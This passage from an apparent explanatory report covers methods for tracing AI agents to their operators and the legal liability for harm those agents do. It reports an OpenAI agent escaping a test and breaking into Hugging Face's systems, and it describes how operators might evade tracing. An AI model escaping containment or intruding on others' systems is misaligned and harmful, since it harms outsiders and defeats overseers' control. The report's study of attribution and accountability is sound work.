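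This method worked almost perfectly when the agent's operator wasn't trying to hide. An operator who is hiding can strip out odd codes, so the investigator instead uses details that the agent needs for its task, such as a particular mix of topic and tone in a phone call. Removing those details makes the agent worse at its task. Chocron and colleagues found that this version still worked against the evasion they tried. However, it can't trace an agent whose operator runs the model on private hardware, which the most determined attackers might do.

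The gap exists even between well-known companies. In 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face contained the attack and OpenAI separately noticed something wrong, but according to Chocron and colleagues, nobody knew whose agent it was until the two investigations connected. Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the traffic and ask it to intervene. Tracing agents would also help the victims of false alarms, since a harmless party that an agent wrongly attacks needs to know whom to sue.

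Legal scholars disagree about what should happen once the agent has been traced. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the harm that agents do to outsiders as an ordinary case for liability or regulation, but stresses that no liability rule can work without records of what each agent did and why. It adds that an agent may repeat one mistake many times before anyone checks. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) wants courts to use interaction logs to find where the agent departed from its task. He proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard, under which an agent should, among other things, check its constraints and keep records.

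*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that holding people responsible will solve only a small share of the problems, and that the law will have to give agents incentives of their own. This would require agents with stable goals that a court could identify, which is hard to achieve with software that anyone can copy or edit. *Operational Agency* (2026) considers harm that emerges from thousands of agents learning from one another, where no single person's choices may be to blame. It suggests that whoever runs the platform should then owe a duty of care.

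The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member said the AI Act was enough.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write a broader product liability directive into national law. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries to people even if it was not at fault, but not for lost money. A trader whom an agent wrongly cuts off usually loses only money, so the directive would not make the agent's seller pay the 19 units.
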